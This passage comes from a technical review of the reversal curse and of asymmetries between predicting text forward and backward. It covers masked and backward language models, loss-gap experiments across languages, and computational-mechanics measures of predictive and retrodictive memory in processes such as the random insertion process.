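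Distance alone can't settle the question, because a model might get from a fact to its reverse by adding the same vector each time. In word vectors, for example, the difference between "king" and "man" is similar to the difference between "queen" and "woman". The researchers therefore subtracted each reverse vector from its forward vector. For comparison, they also subtracted the vectors of other facts, which had the same source, the same relation or nothing in common with the first. They then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to distinguish the true reversals from the other differences. Chance accuracy was 50%.

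With masked fine-tuning, the probe could not distinguish reversals from differences between unrelated facts. With masked language modelling, it mainly confused reversals with differences between facts about the same source. Neither model seems to use a fixed step to reverse a fact, so the researchers conclude that each stores the reversed fact as a second entry.

This conclusion is plausible but not secure. The distance test used only 20 facts. It also compared a vector from just before the model produced B with one from just before it produced A, so the two might differ even if the model drew on the same memory for both. In the distance test, masked fine-tuning grouped facts by source more strongly than masked language modelling did, but the probe suggested the opposite. The two methods also used different kinds of model, which makes such contrasts hard to interpret.

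A linear probe can also miss more complicated connections, as Coda-Forno and colleagues acknowledge. For example, Kim and colleagues found that the matrix for "husband" in their family models also worked for "wife" once they swapped its rows and columns. A test of differences between vectors might not detect this connection. A transformer can apparently develop a shared structure for both directions, but there is little evidence that masked training produces one.

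### What masked diffusion models share

*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* seems to support the opposite conclusion, because it attributes these models' success to shared storage. It first identifies a gap in the usual explanation. Filling the blank in "___ is B" teaches a model to predict A when B comes after the blank. In the reverse question, "B is ___", B comes first, and practice with one order does not necessarily help with the other.

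The paper analyses a model with a single attention layer. Suppose that the blank is at position i and B is at position j. B then adds

α_ij Y_AB

to the score for A. Y_AB is a stored number that measures how strongly B supports the answer A, wherever B appears. α_ij is the attention that the blank pays to B, which depends on their positions. When training fills the blank in "___ is B", it raises Y_AB. With an attention weight of 0.5, a current probability of 0.25 for A and a learning rate of 1, one step raises it by 0.5 × (1 − 0.25), or 0.375. The reverse question uses the same Y_AB, so it benefits too, provided the blank also pays attention to B when B is on its left.

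That depends on how the model represents position. The paper proves, under certain statistical assumptions, that attention scores in the two arrangements are positively correlated for rotary encoding, the method most current language models use. Real models may not meet these assumptions. In one experiment, one-layer diffusion models were trained only on sequences with A before B. On sequences of ten tokens, reverse accuracy was 43.1% with rotary encoding, 99.8% with ALiBi, which only adjusts attention according to distance, and 11.5% with an encoding that mixes position into the stored evidence. A one-layer next-token predictor scored 0%. LLaDA and Dream also showed the correlated attention that the theory predicts, though this doesn't prove that they work the same way.

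The mechanism implies shared storage for only part of the fact. "___ is B" and "B is ___" share an entry because both require predicting A from B. The forward question requires predicting B from A, which uses a different entry, Y_BA. In the four-token table from the one-layer example, the shared entry is in row B, column A, and the forward entry is in row A, column B. Next-token training on the sequence A, B fills only the forward entry. Masked training can fill both by hiding each item in turn, but nothing in the theory links the two entries.

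The theory is therefore compatible with the two entries that Coda-Forno and colleagues describe. They compared the question that asks for B with the question that asks for A, and the theory also has separate entries for these two questions. A direct test of the sharing that the theory predicts would compare "___ > B" with "B < ___".

Other results from Coda-Forno and colleagues fit the theory less well. If raising Y_AB were all that mattered, hiding the source should have been enough for masked language modelling to succeed, but it wasn't. The theory also doesn't explain how a model learns that one relation is the inverse of another. In the theory's simplest form, B makes A more likely wherever B appears, so "glon are more dangerous than ___" should also make "femp" more likely. The trained models never gave that answer, so the relation must also affect whether they use the stored link.

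## The same text modelled forward and backward

Reverse training and masking train one model in both directions. Previous-token prediction instead uses a separate model, trained on reversed text. Each model is tested only in the direction it was trained on, so comparing a backward model with a forward one of the same architecture shows whether text is harder to learn in one direction than in the other. Papadopoulos and colleagues trace the question to Shannon's 1951 letter-guessing test.

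### A small but consistent gap

Papadopoulos and colleagues cut web text into overlapping pieces. The forward and backward models received the same pieces in the same order, with the same training settings. They put a start marker at whichever end the model read first, so that both models had to predict every token of the text.

The main comparison used models with 405 million parameters and a context window of 256 tokens, trained on about 27 billion tokens. In English, the final loss was 2.880 nats per token forward and 2.902 backward, a gap of 0.76%. In French, the losses were 2.788 and 2.862, a gap of 2.65%.

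The English gap of 0.022 nats means the backward model typically gave the correct token about 98% of the probability the forward model gave it. In French the figure was about 93%. Model size mattered much more than direction. Increasing the model from 162 million to 405 million parameters lowered the forward loss in English by 0.20 nats, about nine times the gap between directions.

The gap itself grew with model size. In the next table, a negative number means that the backward model did better.

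| Parameters | English gap | French gap |
|---|---|---|
| 4.9 million | −0.33% | 0.15% |
| 13.7 million | 0.10% | 0.63% |
| 22.0 million | 0.11% | 1.49% |
| 55.6 million | 0.26% | 1.64% |
| 162 million | 0.49% | 2.07% |
| 405 million | 0.76% | 2.65% |

The gap also grew with context length, which the researchers varied from 16 to 512 tokens. With a context of only two tokens, a model only has to learn how often each pair occurs, which is equally easy in both directions. The researchers therefore suspect that the gap comes from connections between distant parts of a text, which models miss when they are small or have short contexts. The effect is not limited to transformers. Two older architectures, GRUs and LSTMs, had smaller gaps, but the forward model always did better in their largest versions.

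The forward model also did better in all 11 languages that the researchers tested. In eight of them, compared using models with 405 million parameters, the gap ranged from 0.61% in English to 2.40% in French and Greek. Hebrew and Arabic had gaps of 2.37% and 1.91%. Although both are written from right to left, computers store their text in the order in which people speak it, so the forward model's advantage is expected there too. Nobody has convincingly explained why the gap in English is so small.

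The tokenizer, which splits text into tokens by merging characters that often occur together, might have favoured the forward model because it was trained on text in its normal order. To test this, the researchers reversed the Greek and French text letter by letter, built new tokenizers from the result and trained new models. The gap barely changed. Four runs in Greek gave a gap of 2.46%, plus or minus 0.18, so chance differences between training runs were also too small to explain it.

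All these gaps are tiny compared with the near-total failure of reverse recall in models fine-tuned on invented facts. The two effects also have different causes, since reverse recall tests a model in an order it was not trained on.

### Multiplying and factoring primes

The chain rule gives a text the same total entropy in both directions, but the losses are equal only if both models learn the text equally well. Papadopoulos and colleagues trained models on multiplication to show how much the losses can differ. Each string contains two primes below 100,000, the smaller one first, followed by their product with its digits reversed. For 19 and 23, whose product is 437, the string is 00019 × 00023 ↔ 7340000000.

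There are 9,592 primes below 100,000. Choosing two of them independently gives an entropy of 2 ln 9592, or 18.34 nats, and putting the smaller prime first reduces this by ln 2, to 17.64 nats. All of this entropy is in the factors p and q when the text is read forward, because they determine the product, and all of it is in the product when the text is read backward, because the product determines the factors. The table compares these ideal values with the trained models' losses, in nats.

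| Part of the string | Forward, ideal | Forward, model | Backward, ideal | Backward, model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller factor, p | 8.98 | 8.98 | 0 | 0.02 |
| Larger factor, q | 8.67 | 8.67 | 0 | 8.41 |
| Product | 0 | 4.55 | 17.64 | 21.56 |

The forward model's total loss was 22.2 nats. It had learned perfectly which numbers are prime but was still imperfect at multiplying them. The backward model's total loss was 30.2 nats according to the paper, although the three parts add up to 29.99. About 3.9 nats came from failing to distinguish products of two primes from other numbers, and another 8.41 came from failing to find q. Given the product and q, the model found p by division almost without error.

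The entropy of q alone is 8.98 nats, so the backward model extracted only 0.57 nats of information about q from the product. Even that probably came from the product's size, not from factoring. A large product requires a large q, and if the primes were spread evenly, the size alone would give about 0.58 nats.

Luo and colleagues object that this test reverses the logic of a calculation as well as the order of the tokens. The objection seems mistaken, because both models read the same strings, one forward and one backward, and the chain rule applies to these strings as to any others.

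The test shows that forward and backward loss can differ greatly even when the entropy is the same in both directions. It is less helpful for understanding ordinary text, which rarely contains anything as hard as factoring, and it does not explain why the forward direction should be easier in every language. Papadopoulos and colleagues therefore offer a second explanation.

### Sparse rules and their inverses

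The second account uses strings of bits. The first half of each string, x, is random, and a fixed rule computes each bit of the second half, y, by adding some of the bits of x. The addition ignores carrying, so 1 + 1 = 0. A matrix of zeros and ones shows which bits of x are added to get each bit of y. The rule is sparse if most entries are zero, so each bit of y depends on only a few bits of x.

A sparse rule usually has a less sparse inverse, as a small example with four bits shows.

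| From x to y | From y to x |
|---|---|
| y₁ = x₁ | x₁ = y₁ |
| y₂ = x₁ + x₂ | x₂ = y₁ + y₂ |
| y₃ = x₂ + x₃ | x₃ = y₁ + y₂ + y₃ |
| y₄ = x₃ + x₄ | x₄ = y₁ + y₂ + y₃ + y₄ |

The forward matrix has seven ones and the inverse has ten. With 30 bits, the numbers would be 59 and 465. A forward model never has to combine more than two bits. A backward model starts with x₄, which depends on all four bits of y. After that it can combine just two bits at a time, since x₃ = x₄ + y₄, but only if it got x₄ right.

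Papadopoulos and colleagues found the same tendency in random 30-by-30 matrices. They also trained transformers on 25-bit rules and found that sparser rules were generally easier to learn. In another experiment, a forward and a backward model first learned a sparse 20-bit rule almost perfectly, though the backward model took much longer. The researchers then changed a few entries in the rule's matrix and trained both models for another 400 steps. With six entries changed, the forward model's loss was 0.367 and the backward model's was 0.387. With two changed, the losses were 0.347 and 0.353, a difference within the margin of error.

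To explain why language is easier to predict forward than backward, the researchers imagine Alice teaching Bob a new way of speaking by giving him examples. Both of them predict words in the order they hear them. Bob can learn the change only if it alters few of the rules he already uses to predict the next word. The same change usually alters more of the rules for predicting the previous word, so a listener who predicted backward would find it harder to learn. If languages keep the changes that people manage to teach each other, they should become easier to predict forward than backward.

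This account correctly predicts the direction of the gap without assuming that causes come before effects in text. But the evidence for it comes from artificial bit strings, and nobody has shown that changes in real languages are sparse in this sense. The account also doesn't predict which languages should have large gaps, and it doesn't rule out the possibility that text takes more memory to model backward than forward.

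### Evidence from other backward models

*Reversal Blessing* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2025) found that the gap also appears in larger models. It compared forward and backward models with 2 and 8 billion parameters, trained on 350 billion tokens of mostly English text. The backward loss was 2.1% to 2.4% higher than the forward loss, about three times the English gap at 405 million parameters. The text and training settings also differed, so model size may not be the only reason for the larger gap.

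Luo and colleagues repeated the comparison under stricter conditions, with 27 GPT-2 models trained on neuroscience papers. The forward and backward models used the same tokenizer and training sequences. The forward models still had slightly lower perplexity (e raised to the power of the average loss), and their advantage again grew with model size.

A third group of models in that study trained on text whose tokens had been reordered by one fixed permutation. The text has the same entropy in this order too, by the chain rule, but the models' perplexity was much higher. Reversal leaves neighbouring tokens next to each other, while the permutation scatters them. The forward and backward models attended much more to nearby tokens than to distant ones, which probably helps explain why reversed text is almost as easy to learn as normal text.

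In *Reverse Modeling in Large Language Models*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained a 7-billion-parameter model from scratch on both normal and reversed text. Its loss curves for the two were almost identical, which seems to contradict the gap. More than half of the individual texts they tested were easier to predict backward.

This is weaker evidence about the gap than the paired experiments. One model learned both directions, so practice in one may have helped with the other. Two curves that look identical on a graph could still differ by 1%. Luo and colleagues also point out that part of the analysis left out the first and last tokens of each text, and without those tokens the two directions need not add up to the same total.

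In the study, the gap varied from text to text. An article about ladybugs in the garden was easier to predict backward, while a repetitive software manual was easier to predict forward. Yu and colleagues take a low backward loss as a sign of coherent writing. When they trained Llama 2 further on the billion tokens that were easiest to predict backward relative to forward, its score on a broad multiple-choice exam rose from 45.3% to 46.2%. Training it instead on the billion tokens at the opposite extreme lowered the score to 41.4%.

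A backward model can have a higher loss than a forward model and still do as well on a test of knowledge. Luo, Ramscar and Love (2024), in *Beyond Human-Like Processing*, tested GPT-2 models on BrainBench, which pairs each of 200 neuroscience abstracts with a version whose results have been altered. A model's answer is the version with the lower perplexity. The backward models had higher perplexity overall but did at least as well as the forward ones, and the largest models of both kinds beat human experts.

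In that experiment, the researchers reversed the text letter by letter, so the two kinds of model worked with different tokens. *PTP* (2026), a method for reconstructing a prompt from a model's response, avoids this problem by reversing the text only after splitting it into tokens. Among the 27 models with a shared tokenizer, forward and backward models again did equally well on BrainBench, which confirmed the main result. The test compares one model's losses on two abstracts, so a slightly higher loss on both need not change the choice.

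On other tests, the direction of training made a large difference. The backward models that Zhang and colleagues trained scored higher than the forward models on four of 11 multiple-choice tests and lower on the other seven. At 8 billion parameters, the backward model scored 31.7% on a test of truthfulness, and the forward model scored 25.0%. On a test of choosing the most plausible ending for a passage, the backward model scored 49.2% and the forward model 71.6%.

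Part of the difference in results comes from the scoring. The forward model's score was the probability of the answer given the question, adjusted for length, and the backward model's was the probability of the question given the answer. The forward method can give a correct answer a low score because its probability is divided among several wordings, such as "dog" and "puppy". The backward method avoids this because it scores the same question for every answer. The results therefore don't show that backward models contain more knowledge about the subjects on which they scored higher.

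### Whether a backward model escapes the reversal curse

In *LEDOM*, Yin, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained backward models with 2 and 7 billion parameters on 435 billion tokens, along with matching forward models. The backward models learned more slowly and ended with a higher loss. At 7 billion parameters, the backward model answered 39.1% of the questions on a trivia test correctly, compared with 57.3% for the forward model, and solved 1.2% of a set of programming problems, compared with 13.4%.

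These scores probably exaggerate the disadvantage. In ordinary text, questions usually come before answers, so a backward model learns to read the answer first and then predict the question. In the tests, it received the question first and had to predict the answer. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that such tests may understate what their model can do.

They also report that the backward model resolves the reversal curse. Given the words "is the author of Harry Potter", it supplied "J.K. Rowling". But backward training seems only to change which questions a model can't answer. A backward model trained on "J.K. Rowling is the author of Harry Potter" reads the title first and then predicts the name, so this test matched the order of its training. A proper test would train it only on sentences that put the name before the title, then give it the name and ask for the title. It would probably fail,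 because nothing in its training would have rewarded that prediction.

This makes a backward model useful alongside a forward one. Yin and colleagues had forward models write 64 solutions to each mathematics problem. They scored each solution by combining its probability under the forward model with the probability that the backward model gave the problem, given that solution, and chose the solution with the best score. For one forward model, this raised accuracy on a competition for high-school students from 16.7% to 23.3%, a gain of two problems out of 30.

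### Whether the training objective is blind to direction

Sahasrabudhe argues that next-token training treats a text and its reversal the same way, and predicts that models trained on the two should have indistinguishable learning curves. This prediction is contradicted by a small measured gap between forward and backward models, which appears in matched pairs across languages and grows with model size.

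The proof goes wrong because it reverses both the text and the causal mask, which determines which tokens a model can see when predicting. The two changes cancel out, so on the sentence "Ada is a composer", the model in the proof still predicts "composer" from "Ada is a". A real backward model keeps the usual mask and has to predict "Ada" from "is a composer".

Part of the argument still holds. The formula for the loss is the same in both directions, so the gap must come from how well the structure of the text suits the model learning it.

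Text has the same total entropy in both directions, so its average entropy per token, which is the total divided by the number of tokens, is also the same. The backward model's extra loss therefore has to come from its mistakes. Yin and colleagues suggest instead that the words before a token give more information about it, on average, than the words after it. This can't be right, because it would make the average higher in the backward direction, and they say themselves that the total is the same.

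### A forward model reading reversed text

Sagawa (2026), in *Stochastic Thermodynamics for Autoregressive Generative Models*, measured a different kind of asymmetry, using a single forward model. In physics, entropy production measures how irreversible a process is by comparing the probability of a series of events with that of the same events in reverse. For a text with tokens y₁ to y_T, the corresponding quantity is

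σ = ln P(y₁, y₂, …, y_T) − ln P(y_T, …, y₂, y₁),

where the same model supplies both probabilities. Its average over texts that the model generates is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, so it is never negative.

Entropy production can be large even when there is no loss gap. Suppose a text repeats A, B, C over and over. A forward model and a backward model can both learn to predict it perfectly, so the loss gap is zero. But in the reversed text, C is followed by B. The forward model gives that order almost no probability, so the entropy production is very large.

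Sagawa had GPT-2 generate about 500 texts of 120 tokens each. When he reversed them token by token, the entropy production was high for nearly all of them. Most of this entropy production is an artifact of syntax. Reversing "This is a book" gives "book a is This", which is improbable because it is ungrammatical, whatever the text is about.

To remove this artifact, he reversed the order of the sentences but kept the word order within each one. The entropy production became much smaller. He then compared 30 short stories about chains of events with 30 lists of unrelated facts, all written by Claude Opus 4.6. In one story, a glass slips from a woman's hand, falls and breaks, and she sweeps up the pieces. One list describes how people play four musical instruments.

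Token-by-token reversal did not separate the stories from the lists. When the order of sentences was reversed instead, the story had higher entropy production than the list in 83% of all possible story-list pairs. GPT-2 is evidently sensitive to the order of events as well as grammar. However, Sagawa does not treat the result as a measure of causal structure, because the prompt given to Claude determined which texts counted as causal, and the test can't distinguish a chain of causes from events that merely follow one another in time.

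## The random insertion process, which takes more memory to model backward

Two ideal models that read the same text in opposite directions reach the same average loss, but one may need to store more information about what it has read. Computational mechanics, a theory that grew out of physics, provides a way to measure this memory. In *Time's Barbed Arrow*, Crutchfield, Ellison and Mahoney (2009) illustrate the theory with the random insertion process, which is simple enough to work out by hand.

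The process produces an endless string of 0s and 1s in repeated rounds. Each round starts with a random bit. If that bit is 1, the process emits another 1. If it is 0, the process inserts a second random bit and then emits a 1. The paper allows any bias, but the example here uses fair bits. Each round produces one of three blocks.

| Block | Probability |
|---|---|
| 11 | 1/2 |
| 001 | 1/4 |
| 011 | 1/4 |

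Nothing in the string marks where a block ends, so the blocks 11, 001, 011 and 11 give 1100101111. A predictor reads this string from left to right and gives probabilities for the next symbol, while a retrodictor reads it from right to left and gives probabilities for the symbol to the left.

### Three classes of past

A perfect predictor doesn't have to remember the whole past. If two pasts give the same probabilities for every possible future, it can treat them as the same. Each class of such pasts is a forward causal state. The random insertion process has three, which match the three points in its rule:

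- In state A, the process is about to emit the first bit of a block. A 0 leads to B and a 1 leads to C.
- In state B, the first bit was a 0 and the process is about to insert the second random bit. Either value leads to C.
- In state C, the process is about to emit the 1 that ends the block, which leads back to A.

The probabilities of the next two symbols show that these are three different states.

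| State | 00 | 01 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/2 |
| B | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

A and B give the same odds for the next symbol alone, but only A can produce two 0s in a row.

A predictor can work out the current state from the string. An inserted 0 always comes right after another 0, so a 0 that comes after a 1 must be the first bit of a block, and it leads to B. From then on, each new symbol determines the next state. During a run of 1s the process alternates between A and C, so the predictor has to keep track of which state the process is in. A fixed number of recent symbols isn't always enough to recover this, because a run can be longer than that. The only past that never reveals the state is an endless run of 1s, which has probability zero.

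The causal states and the transitions between them make up the epsilon-machine of the process. *Computational Mechanics* (Shalizi and Crutchfield, 1999) proves that, under fairly mild conditions, the epsilon-machine is the unique minimal model that predicts perfectly. A predictor that made fewer distinctions would have to lump together pasts from different causal states, and would then give the wrong probabilities for at least one of them.

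The process visits A and C once in every block and B in half of the blocks. A block has 2.5 symbols on average, so the probability of being in state A is 1/2.5, or 0.4. The probability is also 0.4 for C, and it is 0.2 for B.

### Four classes of future

A retrodictor can treat two futures as the same if they give the same probabilities for every possible past. Futures grouped this way form the reverse causal states. *Prediction, Retrodiction, and The Amount of Information Stored in the Present* (Ellison, Mahoney and Crutchfield, 2009) shows how to derive these states from the forward machine. The past and the future are independent once the forward state is known, so a future gives evidence about the past only through the probabilities it gives to the forward states A, B and C.

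Suppose the future starts with a run of 1s followed by a 0. The 0 comes after a 1, so it starts a block, and the process must be in A just before emitting it. One symbol earlier, the process is in C. Two symbols earlier, it is in A or B, since both can emit a 1 and move to C. Three symbols earlier, it is in C again, and so on. An odd number of 1s therefore means the process is now in C, and an even number means it is in A or B. A is twice as common as B, and both emit a 1 half the time, so in the even case the odds are two to one in favour of A.

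If the future starts with a 0, the 1s after it show whether it is the first bit of a block or an inserted bit. This gives four classes in total. (The papers call them D, E, F and G, but E is also the symbol for excess entropy, so they are W, X, Y and Z here.)

| Reverse state | The future starts with | Forward state now | Preceding symbol, and the reverse state it leads to |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | an odd number of 1s | C | 1 (probability 3/4), to X; 0 (1/4), to Y |
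| X | an even number of 1s, at least two | A (2/3) or B (1/3) | 1 (2/3), to W; 0 (1/3), to Z |
| Y | a 0, then an odd number of 1s | B | 0, to Z |
| Z | a 0, then an even number of 1s or none | A | 1, to W |

The backward model needs an extra state, X, because a 1 read backward from C could have come from either A or B. This ambiguity doesn't arise in the forward direction, where the current state and the next symbol always determine the next state. X represents the uncertainty as odds of two to one between A and B, so it is a belief state in the narrow sense.

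### Equal entropy, unequal memory

The statistical complexity of a process is the entropy of the distribution over its causal states. For the forward machine it is

C+ = −0.4 log₂ 0.4 − 0.2 log₂ 0.2 − 0.4 log₂ 0.4 = 1.5219 bits.

The probabilities of the reverse states follow from the forward ones. W occurs whenever the process is in C, so it has probability 0.4. Z occurs when the process is in A and the next symbol is a 0, which has probability 0.4 × 1/2, or 0.2. In the same way, Y has probability 0.2 × 1/2, or 0.1. X covers the cases in which A or B emits a 1, which add up to 0.3. The entropy of 0.4, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.2 is

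C− = 1.8464 bits.

Causal irreversibility, defined as C+ minus C−, is −0.3245 bits for this process, so retrodiction takes more memory than prediction. Crutchfield and colleagues use the same definition but print the value without the minus sign.

A fraction of a bit of memory makes sense as an average over many copies of the process. In *Causal Asymmetry in a Quantum World*, Thompson, Garner and colleagues (2017) explain that for large N, modelling N copies takes about N times the statistical complexity of one. For 1,000 copies, a predictor would need about 1,522 bits and a retrodictor about 1,846.

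Fair bits are not a special case. Let p be the probability that the first bit is a 0, and q the probability that an inserted bit is a 0. From the general state probabilities that Ellison and colleagues give, it follows that retrodiction takes

H(pq) / (p + 2)

more bits than prediction whenever p and q are both strictly between 0 and 1. H(pq) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability pq. With fair bits, pq is 1/4 and the result is again 0.3245.

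The string is equally predictable in both directions, even though modeling it backward takes more memory. In the forward direction, the next symbol is uncertain only in states A and B, where it is a fair bit, so the entropy rate is 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6 bits per symbol. In the backward direction, the previous symbol is uncertain only in states W and X. Its odds are three to one in W, for an entropy of 0.8113 bits, and two to one in X, for an entropy of 0.9183 bits. The weighted average is 0.4 × 0.8113 + 0.3 × 0.9183, which is also 0.6 bits per symbol.

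The chain rule makes the two rates equal for every stationary process, one whose probabilities are the same at every point in the string. Perfect forward and backward models of the random insertion process would therefore have the same loss, even though the backward model needs about 21% more memory.

It is less clear that producing the string backward takes more memory. A three-state machine can do it by following the forward transitions in reverse, with probabilities adjusted by Bayes' rule. From C, this machine emits a 1 and moves to A half the time, emits a 1 and moves to B a quarter of the time, and otherwise emits a 0 and moves to B. It spends as much time in each state as the forward machine does, so its states have an entropy of only 1.5219 bits.

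But a retrodictor can't use this machine to keep track of the string. When the machine emits a 1 from C, it moves to either A or B. That move determines the next symbol, but the symbols emitted so far don't show which state it moved to. The retrodictor needs the additional 0.3245 bits because it can rely only on the symbols already read. In *Information Symmetries in Irreversible Processes*, Ellison, Mahoney and colleagues (2011) point out that machines whose states can't be followed from their output are sometimes much smaller than the epsilon-machine.

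### What the past and the future share

The forward state depends only on the past and the reverse state only on the future. Their joint distribution describes how they are related.

| | W | X | Y | Z | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| B | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| C | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Total | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1 |

(The general formula for this table in *Time's Barbed Arrow* is wrong, but the paper's figures for fair bits are right, and the longer paper by Ellison and colleagues gives a correct formula.)

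The excess entropy, E, is the mutual information between the whole past and the whole future. It measures how much knowing everything before a given point reduces the uncertainty about everything after it. Calculating it directly would mean comparing infinitely long strings, but the causal states provide a shortcut:

E = I[S+; S−],

where S+ is the forward state, S− is the reverse state and I is the mutual information between them. The forward state keeps everything in the past that bears on the future, so replacing the past with S+ loses none of the shared information. The reverse state keeps everything in the future that bears on the past, so the same is true of replacing the future with S−.

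For the random insertion process, the forward state has an entropy of 1.5219 bits. The reverse state determines the forward state except in reverse state X, where two forward states are possible with odds of two to one. The average remaining uncertainty is 0.3 × 0.9183, or 0.2755 bits, so the excess entropy is 1.5219 − 0.2755 = 1.2464 bits.

Starting from the entropy of the reverse states, 1.8464 bits, gives the same excess entropy. States A and B each leave two equally likely reverse states, or one bit of uncertainty, and C leaves none. The average uncertainty is 0.6 bits, and 1.8464 − 0.6 = 1.2464. Excess entropy is always the same in both directions, so it doesn't measure how much more memory one direction takes.

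The bidirectional machine tracks both states at once. Only five pairs can occur: AX and AZ with probability 0.2 each, BX and BY with probability 0.1 each, and CW with probability 0.4. Their entropy, 2.1219 bits, is the memory needed to predict and retrodict from the same point. Two separate machines would need 3.3683 bits, because each would store the 1.2464 bits they have in common. *Taxonomy of Prediction* (Jurgens and Crutchfield, 2025) uses the bidirectional machine to divide the information in a single prediction into fourteen quantities, all of which can be calculated exactly.

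Crypticity is the part of this memory that the past and the future do not share. It is 2.1219 − 1.2464 = 0.8755 bits, which is also the sum of the 0.2755 and 0.6 bits of uncertainty calculated above. The name comes from an analogy with cryptography, which hides the structure of a message in a stream of data.

A predictor has to store 1.5219 bits, although the past and the future share only 1.2464, because it must keep track of differences that may never affect what follows. It must distinguish A from B, because only A can be followed by two 0s. But half the time the next symbol is a 1, and both states then lead to C. After that, the future doesn't depend on which of the two states the process was in. The stored information that goes unused in this way averages 0.2755 bits.

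A retrodictor wastes more memory. For example, it must distinguish X from Z because in X the process might be in B. But two-thirds of the time in X, the process is in A, and the past then looks the same as it does in Z. Such distinctions account for the other 0.6 bits. Later papers define "crypticity" more narrowly. *How Hidden are Hidden Processes?* (Mahoney, Ellison and colleagues, 2011) uses it for the gap between the statistical complexity and the excess entropy in one direction, which is 0.2755 bits for the forward machine.

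### Other processes

A comparison with four other processes shows that causal irreversibility and crypticity are different properties. The even process emits random bits, except that the number of 1s between two 0s is always even. The golden mean process never emits two 0s in a row. The figures for both assume that 0 and 1 are equally likely whenever both are allowed. All values are in bits.

| Process | C+ | C− | Excess entropy |
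|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 repeated forever | 1.585 | 1.585 | 1.585 |
| Even process | 0.918 | 0.918 | 0.918 |
| Golden mean process | 0.918 | 0.918 | 0.252 |
| Random insertion process | 1.522 | 1.846 | 1.246 |
| Three-symbol process | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

The golden mean process has high crypticity but no causal irreversibility. The repeating sequence also has none, although its entropy production by Sagawa's measure is very large. The two measures can disagree because causal irreversibility compares the memory of a perfect forward model with that of a perfect backward model.

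The three-symbol process from Ellison and colleagues in 2011 is the simplest example of how an asymmetry can arise. After a 0 or a 2, the next symbol is a 0 or a 1 with equal probability. After a 1, it is a 1 or a 2. A predictor can therefore treat 0 and 2 as the same, and needs only two states. A retrodictor can't, because a 2 always comes after a 1 and a 0 never does, so it needs a separate state for each of the three symbols.

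The difference can be much larger. The same paper describes a process with two forward states and infinitely many reverse states. In the first forward state, the process emits a 0, 1 or 2 with equal probability and moves to the second state if it emits a 2. In the second state, it emits a 0 or 1 with equal probability and returns to the first state if it emits a 0. To predict the next symbol, a model only has to remember whether the last symbol other than a 1 was a 0 or a 2.

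Retrodiction is harder when the future starts with a run of 1s followed by a 0. The second state emits 1s more often than the first, so each additional 1 makes the second state more likely. If the run contains k 1s, the odds of the first state to the second are 2^k to 3^k. These odds are different for every k, so a perfect retrodictor has to count the 1s exactly, however many there are. The average memory in bits is still finite, because long runs are rare.

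Thompson and colleagues compare the asymmetry to a glass that falls and shatters. The position, speed and orientation of the glass are enough to predict how the pieces will scatter, but working backward may require information about every piece. The glass is only an illustration, because the theory doesn't imply that prediction is always easier. Reversing the random insertion process gives a process that takes 1.8464 bits of memory to predict and 1.5219 to retrodict. Their paper also describes a family of processes in which the forward memory can be arbitrarily large while the reverse memory stays below 1.6 bits.

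Most complicated processes seem to be irreversible. Ellison and colleagues surveyed small epsilon-machines in which all the transitions out of a state are equally likely. Of the 78 machines with three states and two symbols, a group that includes the random insertion process with fair bits, 24 were irreversible. With six states, 1,119,623 out of 1,132,613 were irreversible, or about 99%. Each machine counts equally in the survey, so the percentages do not measure how common irreversibility is among processes in the world.

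### What the theory assumes

*Pattern Discovery and Computational Mechanics* (Shalizi and Crutchfield, 2000) restricts the theory to sequences of discrete symbols from a stationary process. This excludes processes that start one way and end another, such as a letter that opens with a greeting and closes with a signature.

The calculations also assume that the process is known exactly. The rule determines everything about the random insertion process, but someone with only a sample of the string would first have to estimate the probabilities. In their 2009 paper, Ellison and colleagues warn that estimates of excess entropy from data can converge so slowly, even for simple processes, that the calculation becomes intractable. Statistical complexity measures only the memory needed to track a process once it is known, not the effort of learning it.

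A perfect predictor needs at least this much memory, but a good approximation may need far less. In the process with infinitely many reverse states, a run of ten 1s before a 0 gives the second state a probability of more than 98%. A retrodictor that stopped counting at ten would need only 12 states and lose almost no accuracy.

The minimum also applies only to classical memory. Thompson and colleagues studied a process based on a biased coin that has two forward states and three reverse states, and proved that the best quantum models of it need the same amount of memory in both directions. They did not prove this for every process.

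Finally, the theory sets no limit on computation. It counts the bits needed to store the current state, but not the steps needed to find that state or predict from it. Finzi and colleagues object to the same assumption in Shannon's information theory, from which computational mechanics takes its measures. They propose an alternative called epiplexity, which measures the structure that an observer with limited computing power can learn from data.

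## Transformers trained on hidden-state processes, and whether the theory explains the failures

Computational mechanics can help explain why trained networks fail at backward inference only if those networks hold something like the states it describes. Since 2024, several groups have looked for such states by training transformers on random processes with known hidden states.

### One step of belief updating

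One process they often use, Mess3, has three hidden states and produces a string of the letters A, B and C. Each state has its own letter. At each step, the process stays in its current state with probability 0.9 or moves to one of the other two with probability 0.05 each. It then emits the letter of the state it is now in with probability 0.85, or one of the other two letters with probability 0.075 each.

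An observer who knows these rules but sees only the letters can't be sure of the hidden state. The observer's belief state is the list of probabilities for the three states, and each new letter changes it according to

η′ = ηT(x) / (ηT(x)**1**).

Here η is the row of current probabilities, x is the new letter and **1** is a column of ones. T(x) is a table whose entry in row i and column j is the probability that a process in state i moves to state j and emits x. Dividing by ηT(x)**1** makes the new probabilities add up to 1. The formula applies Bayes' rule one letter at a time.

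Before any letters appear, each state has probability 1/3. If the first letter is A, the rule gives probabilities of 0.85 for A's state and 0.075 for each of the others. If the next letter is B, the probabilities become 0.355 for A's state, 0.593 for B's and 0.052 for C's. B's state is now the most likely, but A's state is still more likely than C's because of the earlier A.

We can draw each belief state as a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one hidden state. Seeing an A maps the whole triangle to a smaller, distorted copy towards A's corner, and the other letters do the same for their corners. Further letters shrink the copies again, so the possible belief states form a fractal. Three hidden states can generate the string, but a perfect predictor must distinguish infinitely many belief states.

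### A fractal in the activations

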